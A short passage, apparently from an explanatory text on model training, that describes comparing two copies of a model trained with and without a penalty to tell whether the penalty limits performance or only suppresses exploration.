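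Finally, the developer can copy the model late in training and continue training one copy with the penalty and the other without it. If the copy without the penalty starts to solve more tasks, the penalty was limiting the agent's performance. If nothing changes, the penalty may be harmless, or the agent may have stopped trying the penalised behaviour and so have no successes to learn from. Comparing both copies with the model that never had the penalty helps to distinguish these cases.
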